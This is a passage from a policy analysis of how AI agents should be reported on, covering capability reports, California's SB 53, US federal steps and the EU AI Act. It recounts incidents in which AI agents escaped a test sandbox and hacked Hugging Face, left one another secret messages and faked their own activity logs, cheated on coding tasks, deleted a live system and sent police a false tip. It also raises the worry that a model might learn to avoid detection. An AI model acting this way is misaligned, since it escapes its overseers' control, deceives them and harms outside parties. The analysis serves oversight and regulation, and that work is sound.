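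A company could accurately quote 11 hours to make its model look modest or 270 hours to impress investors. A capability report therefore needs to give each score with its margin of error and the conditions of the test: the set of tasks, the tools, the instructions, the safeguards in force and the treatment of cheating. METR believes that the instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

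For a regulator, the cheating may be more informative than the horizon, because an agent that looks for ways around a test might also look for ways around a spending limit. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught the behaviour and passed on what it found. That is much less reassuring now, because the day after METR published on 26 June, OpenAI let an ExploitGym run continue despite an alert. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. A report that finds no misbehaviour is therefore of little use unless it also explains how thoroughly the testers looked for it.

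### What the agent can reach and change

A useful report would have nine fields: the model and version; the agent's tools and credentials; the actions it can take that cannot be undone; how long it can run without human approval; how many copies run at once; the outside systems it can reach; test results with safeguards on and off; observed use; and the changes that would require updating the report.

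A report should name the agent's model and version so that, when someone discovers a fault in a model, a regulator can decide which products to restrict and which operators to warn. Nearly all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so one fault could affect dozens of products. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose between models from different companies, so only the customer's own report would identify the model in use.

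An agent's tools and credentials determine what it can affect, so they bear most directly on whether to allow a use. The best evidence on how agents' tools are changing comes from AISI's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 packages that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All the packages follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by, for example, editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees each checked 100 of the tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

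Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the packages. Among these, action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all of those downloads included the ability to act. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures still mostly reflect what programmers are doing. But the number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The study was part of a project with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of agents moving money.

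Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and had to count each download of a package as one use of every tool inside it. The data also exclude tools that companies build for themselves. The figures are good evidence of what developers are making and trying out, but weaker evidence of what agents do every day.

The growth of general-purpose tools also makes this field harder to fill in well. The use and risk of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are obvious, but the entry "web browser" is much less helpful, because an agent with a browser can read a page, buy a car or download malware. For such a tool, the operator should list the accounts the agent can access and any websites it cannot open.

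Actions that cannot be undone should have their own field in the report because a regulator might require human approval for them. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a case from December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool uses by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't show how bad the worst of them could be, so a list of the possible actions is more useful than a rate.

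The field for outside systems is mainly there so that, if an agent goes wrong, the regulator can warn the parties whose systems it might have touched. Those parties often can't work out for themselves that they might be affected. In the Index, 21 agents have no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. Only seven publish stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The report should separate the systems the agent has permission to use from those it could technically reach. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use Hugging Face's servers, so a list of permissions alone would have left Hugging Face out.

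### Time without approval and number of copies

How long an agent works without human approval affects how much damage it can do before anyone notices, and how much a company's assurance that a person is "in the loop" means. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible for software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder and need more correction.

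Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool uses, which the company treats as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes would probably be hardest to spot.

These figures date from February 2026, and the approval process has since changed. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval by default on most of its paid plans. The check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this to most Claude apps. The company reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its own tests, which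 may well be true, since people get tired of clicking "approve". The field should therefore record who or what approves an action, as well as how long the agent runs. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells agents, argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Recording who or what approves actions would not impose that requirement.

The number of copies matters for estimating the worst case and for deciding how urgently to order a halt. If a thousand copies each have a spending limit of 1,000 euros, together they can spend 1,000,000 euros. Copies can also affect one another, as the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did. Stein suggests that many financial agents could withdraw money at once and cause a bank run, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. The operator will usually have to supply the number of copies.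 Anthropic, for example, would struggle to count its customers' agents because it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one agent's session.

### Test results with safeguards on and off

A regulator needs results with safeguards off, which measure elicited capability, and results with safeguards on, which are closer to what customers will get. The gap between them indicates how much depends on the safeguards. If an agent makes unauthorised purchases in 1% of tests with its safeguards and 2% without them, a failed safeguard is a minor problem. If the second figure is 40%, a failure is an emergency, and the regulator might want proof that the safeguard is reliable before allowing the product. Outsiders can do this testing if the developer cooperates. METR, for example, had access to both the final model and a version without safeguards for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

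Few companies publish such results for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including eight about safety, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Nine of the 30 had published capability scores, often without matching safety results.

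The gaps were largest for agents that businesses set up for themselves, where 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, for instance, names the firm that tested the security of its Breeze agents but doesn't disclose the method or the results.

The Index covers public information up to the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test the agents. An empty entry may mean that a company ran tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index is therefore strong evidence that a regulator cannot rely on published material, but poor evidence of how safe the agents are.

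### Observed use and changes

The observed-use field lets the regulator check whether the report's other entries match reality. It might include the number of tasks, the most common actions, how often people corrected or stopped the agent, and how often a safeguard blocked it. Usage can change even when the product hasn't. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25% in seven months.

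This information is hard to collect. Rao and colleagues list the obstacles in their NIST study. There are no trusted standards for monitoring, and it is often unclear what to measure. Records of what an agent did may be scattered across several companies' systems. A business may not be able to see what an outside application does with its data, and some employees use AI through personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. Often there is no agreed set of right answers to check an agent's work against. Monitoring also costs money and requires staff with scarce skills. The study catalogues what practitioners find difficult and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but several would affect almost any operator trying to fill in this field.

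Anthropic's own figures have similar weaknesses. Its Claude model did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The company often could not tell whether an action was real. An agent that appeared to be trading cryptocurrency might have been in a simulation, and some of the most alarming activity was probably security testing. A report on observed use should therefore explain how the operator counted and what it could not see.

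The last field lists the changes that require a new report. Rao and colleagues record this as an open question among practitioners, who ask how often to re-evaluate a system and what should trigger a re-evaluation. A new model version, new tools, new data sources and the removal of an approval step should all require a new report. Many supply contracts give the supplier a general right to update its service, so an operator's agent may gain a new ability overnight. Legal 500's article on Muse recommends that the contract state who decides whether to switch on new functions. Without such a term, the operator might not know that its report is out of date.

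### A worked example: the purchasing agent

In this invented example, a group of 12 hospitals uses an agent to buy gloves, syringes and other disposable supplies. In March, the agent only drafts orders, and purchasing staff check and send each one. In June, the group lets the agent send orders and pay invoices itself.

| Field | March: drafts orders | June: sends orders and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 4.1 | Unchanged |
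| Tools and credentials | Reads stock records and five suppliers' catalogues; writes draft orders | Also sends orders and pays invoices, up to €5,000 each and €20,000 a day per copy |
| Actions that cannot be undone | None | Payments; orders more than two hours old |
| Time without human approval | 10 minutes, until a draft is ready | Up to 24 hours; staff review a list each morning |
| Copies running at once | 12, one per hospital | 12, with a combined limit of €240,000 a day |
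| Outside systems: permitted | Five suppliers' catalogues, read only | Five suppliers' ordering systems; the bank's payment system |
| Outside systems: technically reachable | The same five | Any bank account to which the bank can send money |
| Tests, safeguards on | 9 wrong drafts in 300 | As before; paid 2 of 200 false invoices |
| Tests, safeguards off | 12 wrong drafts in 300 | As before; paid 38 of 200 false invoices |
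| Observed use | 400 drafts a week; staff corrected 5% | None yet; first figures due after 30 days |
| Changes that require an update | New model version, tool or supplier; less human approval | Also any higher payment limit |

The model has not changed between March and June, so its benchmark scores are the same, but almost everything that would concern a regulator has changed.

The March entry for observed use is one of the most important for June. Staff were correcting 5% of the 400 drafts each week, or about 20. Once nobody checks the orders before they go out, those mistakes will reach suppliers unless the agent improves or another safeguard catches them. Some will be trivial, but one might leave a ward without syringes. A regulator who saw only the test results would underestimate the problem, since the error rate in the tests was 3%. The rate in real use may be higher because real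 stock records are messier than test data.

In the payment tests, by contrast, the agent paid 1% of the false invoices with safeguards on and 19% with them off. Nearly all of the protection depends on the main safeguard, a program that compares each invoice with an order. If that program stopped working one afternoon, the group could lose up to €240,000 before staff saw the list the next morning. The report has to give this combined figure because the limit on any single copy is far lower.

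After comparing the two versions, a regulator or the group's own board could allow the change with conditions. It might restrict payments to the bank accounts of the five known suppliers, which would close most of the gap between the systems the agent is permitted to use and those it can reach, with few drawbacks. It might also keep human approval for orders of critical items during the first month, until there are figures on observed use. If something did go wrong, the report already lists the bank and the five suppliers as the parties to call. It would take a test to establish whether the group could halt all 12 copies quickly.

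### Trade secrets, security and cost

The nine fields don't require companies to disclose training data, source code or the inner workings of a model. Companies will still object that the report would reveal trade secrets, and participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information was proprietary. A list of tools does reveal something about a product, but customers can already see most of those tools. Results from tests with safeguards off are more sensitive, and a regulator could receive those in confidence and publish only a summary.

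METR's evaluation is a partial precedent. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and accounts of internal incidents under a non-disclosure agreement. In return, OpenAI could review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that the review led to no changes it considered problematic. It also rightly warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since a regulator can't let a company decide what it concludes, even if it agrees to keep the company's information confidential.

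The security objection is stronger, because a list of an agent's credentials and every system it can reach would be very useful to an attacker. The report can reduce this risk by describing the type and scope of each credential ("can pay up to €5,000") without including the credential itself. Totals are also safer than detailed logs. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its users, even without names. But a regulator that held thousands of these reports would still be a target, however carefully they were drafted. That is a good reason to leave the most detailed material with the company and give the regulator a right to inspect it there.

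Testing an agent on long tasks is expensive, which is a serious concern for smaller operators, and a hospital group is unlikely to employ anyone who can do it. The burden is smaller if each company reports what it already has. The developer can test the model once and give the results to every customer, and the operator can add its own tools, limits and number of copies, most of which are settings it chose. Some of the fields may also be cheaper to assess in other ways. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a method of scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. Code inspection could confirm that an approval step exists, but it couldn't show whether the model would try to get around it.

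Some operators might save money by reporting. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* describes large companies that ban their suppliers from using agents, even for harmless jobs such as restocking. A supplier with a credible report could ask for an exception. Regulators can avoid a similar mistake by requiring less information about agents that can do less harm. The hospitals' March agent could not send orders or spend money, so a one-page form without the safeguards-off tests would have been enough. The full report should be due in June, before the agent makes its first payment.

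## What must be reported under United States law?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closer than any other American law to requiring a capability report. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. The state office that receives those reports said the Hugging Face breach was not such an incident. No federal law required the breach to be reported either.

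### What developers have to disclose

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later training of the same model. The law calls such a company a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to this group. The law has no separate rules for agents and doesn't require an operator to report anything unless it is also the developer, so the hospital group whose agent buys syringes would have nothing to file, even if a payment went seriously wrong.

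Most of the disclosures concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

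A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must also cover how the company protects its models from theft, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, notes that the law sets no particular standards for the framework's content. A company therefore writes its own rules, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks them.

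Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. These reports omit most of what a regulator would want to know about a deployed agent, including its tools, its permissions and the number of copies running. The developer could not supply much of this at release, because customers decide it later.

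A developer must publish the transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties for use. OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity, so it would never have had to publish a report on that model.

SB 53 covers such models through confidential reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through records requests.

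This is the only part of the law through which a regulator could routinely learn about an agent before release, but it depends on the developer having made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that requiring a company to report its risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives it a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. The framework reduces this problem a little, because it must describe how the company assesses internal use and the company must follow it.

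Employees may also provide information. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical incident risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover outside testers.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

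Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to OES. The statute lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
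4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that is slow to notice an incident can still report it on time. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline.

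The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can file reports too, although OES has to review only reports from developers. The moderator of DseWiki could have filed one in June if he had known that the spam came from AI agents.

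The attorney general and OES may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 OES will produce an annual summary without company names. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the affected party, so a developer could report on time, as the law requires, while the company its agents had broken into was still trying to identify the intruder.

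The penalty for a missed report is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report incidents, although they have the same duty to do so.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

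At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The categories that depend on harm clearly do not apply. OpenAI's agents took private code and credentials from Hugging Face, but there is no sign that anyone lost a frontier model's weights, and no one was injured. OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The damage was also far too small to count as a catastrophe.

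The deception category is harder to dismiss. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task, and that public accounts did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later investigation partly answered that question. Mission Local reports that METR found agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like deception on most definitions, though a lawyer could still argue about whether deception requires intent. The sandbox was a control and the logs were a form of monitoring, so the agents probably subverted both.

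KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when the breach happened. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the text. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its ExploitGym run to measure hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as anyone knows, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business.

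The breach must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the case for a report probably fails on this requirement. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial loss and no injuries to be remote from mass casualties. One can reasonably argue that the breach did meet the requirement, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But it would be hard to prove that the breach demonstrated a higher risk of a billion-dollar disaster, and the statute doesn't define how large an increase is "material". OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, although OES reached it before METR published its findings in late August.

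A report to OES would have added little anyway. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. OpenAI also would not have had to answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena list, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before.

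A reporting duty that covered the DseWiki case might have been more useful. Visits to the wiki suggest that OpenAI had found those agents by 21 June. If so, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 6 July, three days before the first recorded action against Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki case either.

It is hard to tell how well the law works for the incidents it does cover. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has had no reportable incidents or has had some and failed to report them.

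### Should a report require actual harm?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The committee had earlier supported making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but the enacted law does not require this.

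A harm requirement is easy to apply because a company will usually know whether its model has injured someone. "Loss of control" and "deception" are open to interpretation, and developers reasonably want clear rules when a missed report could lead to a fine. A wide definition might also require companies to report a lot of minor misbehaviour from testing. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating repeatedly on coding tasks, and an office that received a report on every such attempt might overlook a serious incident.

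In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised wider objections to the bill. They argued that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would obtain the summaries on internal use.

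Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also had a political reason to compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He still regards SB 53 as a strong law, though he told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

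The main argument against requiring harm is that it excludes the incidents from which the state could learn most. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a government doesn't need a special report to learn about a disaster with massive damage or loss of life. In its findings, the legislature describes the purpose of reporting as keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", which suggests that they should hear about a danger before it hurts anyone. Arnold and Llerena also criticise the deception category for requiring a company to establish too much before it reports. Often only further investigation can settle whether an incident shows increased risk, and the report is supposed to help start that investigation.

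This argument is stronger, at least for a report as short as California's. The law requires only four pieces of information within 15 days and allows corrections, so the industry's concerns about cost and uncertainty are less persuasive than they would be if it required a full investigation in that time. Arnold and Llerena propose a wide definition for brief reports and a narrower one for more demanding disclosures, which would address much of the concern about cost.

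Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is true of the rules on which companies it covers, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to them every year. That review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing the definition will probably take another bill.

### OpenAI's amendment and the state's lawsuit

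By early September, OpenAI was calling on California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed SB 1047 two years before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for signs that they might bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wants stronger protection against models bypassing a developer's internal security.

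The amendment would address the law's weak coverage of unreleased models. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's three breaches, which also did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But it would not cover many of the other incidents of 2026. Anyone could edit DseWiki, so the agents there had no security to bypass and no confidential information to expose. Anthropic's visa applications and the false police tip would fall outside the wording for similar reasons. The passage that Engadget quotes also calls only for monitoring, and a developer could monitor its agents without telling anyone what it found.

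California has relied on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its poorly secured tests created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a court to order changes at the company and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every proven violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about dozens of losses of control it had not made public. If that is right, the attorney general learned about most of them by investigating the company after a public scandal. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, had also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General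 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

### Other states and the general federal rules

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define the term identically. The Hugging Face breach would therefore be difficult to classify as a critical safety incident in New York and Illinois for the same reasons, and a shorter reporting deadline makes no difference if the incident doesn't qualify.

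The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after becoming aware of it. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. These figures predate the final text and may have changed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers would have to register from November 2026. Illinois also appears to have a 72-hour deadline.

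Some general disclosure rules also apply to AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. A company has four business days to disclose an incident after determining that it is material. The rule did not cover OpenAI in July, because it was not a public company. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the rule may soon apply to it.

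All 50 states also require notification when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. These rules are the most likely to help the affected company's users. But the company that suffers the breach often has to send the notices, so a developer's failed test can leave another company with the legal work. IBTimes UK reports that the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests.

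The table compares the main reporting duties. An empty cell means that the detail is not established.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Made public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | OES; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | No, apart from an anonymised annual summary | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
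| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours from awareness, in the 2025 bill | | | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, in the 2025 bill |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | 72 hours, unconfirmed | | | |
| SEC rule for public companies | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days from finding it material | Investors | Yes | |
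| State breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | People affected and, in some cases, regulators | Varies | Varies |

According to CNA, an agent can behave alarmingly in a test without triggering any of these rules if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or specific rule for its industry. The agent that made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet is a likely example. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that concealed known dangers from consumers, and the Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer crime laws. Those powers let the government punish misconduct after it comes to light, but they don't require a developer to disclose it.

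### What Washington has asked for

According to CNA, Congress had at least two relevant proposals before it by mid-September. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it caused no harm. It would therefore include the incidents that the state laws do not cover. The other would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable care to prevent harm.

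The White House has acted without waiting for legislation. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the Force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Within days, Anthropic disclosed the visa applications that one of its models had submitted to the State Department. Hoefer writes that the Force responded by telling developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

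Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

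The task force's demand that developers report incidents "immediately" is not necessarily stricter than a 72-hour deadline, because it doesn't specify when the obligation starts or what counts as an incident. A developer might think it has complied if it reports as soon as it has confirmed an incident, which in OpenAI's case could be months after the event. The task force's instruction also does not by itself create a legal duty or a penalty. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance of 16 October defines a control incident in a way that requires no injury, but The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the guidance's practices as voluntary.

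Developers may also worry that prosecutors will read their reports. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its work includes guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Hoefer notes that candid reports could be as useful to prosecutors as to plaintiffs. A company may therefore report less than it knows, or wait for its lawyers before reporting, unless the new process limits how officials can use the information.

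A federal process could eventually change reporting duties in California too. SB 53 allows OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and aims to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose the substitute would no longer have to report separately to California, but it would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard, even if that standard was voluntary at the federal level.

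The White House's most recent commitments concern internal controls. On 3 December, officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to discuss the AI safety accord the companies had signed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by then. CNA's account gives no date for the incident reporting process.

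## Does European law reach an agent that fails during testing?

The European Union's AI Act has a wider reporting duty than California's SB 53. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, including some that injure nobody. But it mainly regulates products on the market, and in most of the 2026 cases the agents were still in training or testing. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, says the rules apply once an agent leaves its test and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament reject that reading, legal scholars are unsure about it, and no court has decided the question.

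### What developers must report, and how fast

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the clause quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The clause doesn't require them to tell the affected party.

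The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

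Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The Act doesn't explain, for instance, how much damage to property is "serious".

A voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. Developers can sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has not accepted the Code's deadlines, but Article 55 still applies to any of its models that are capable enough.

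The table lists the Code's deadlines for a first report beside those in Article 73, a separate rule for "high-risk" systems. The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
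| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code asks for much more than California's "short and plain statement". A report should give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must eventually add a root cause analysis. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must keep these reports for at least five years.

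The Commission published a standard form for the reports in November 2025. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. That should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that screened job applicants could therefore fall under Article 73, but the agent that booked the Lisbon trip would not. Companies report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

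The deadline starts once the company knows of a possible serious incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

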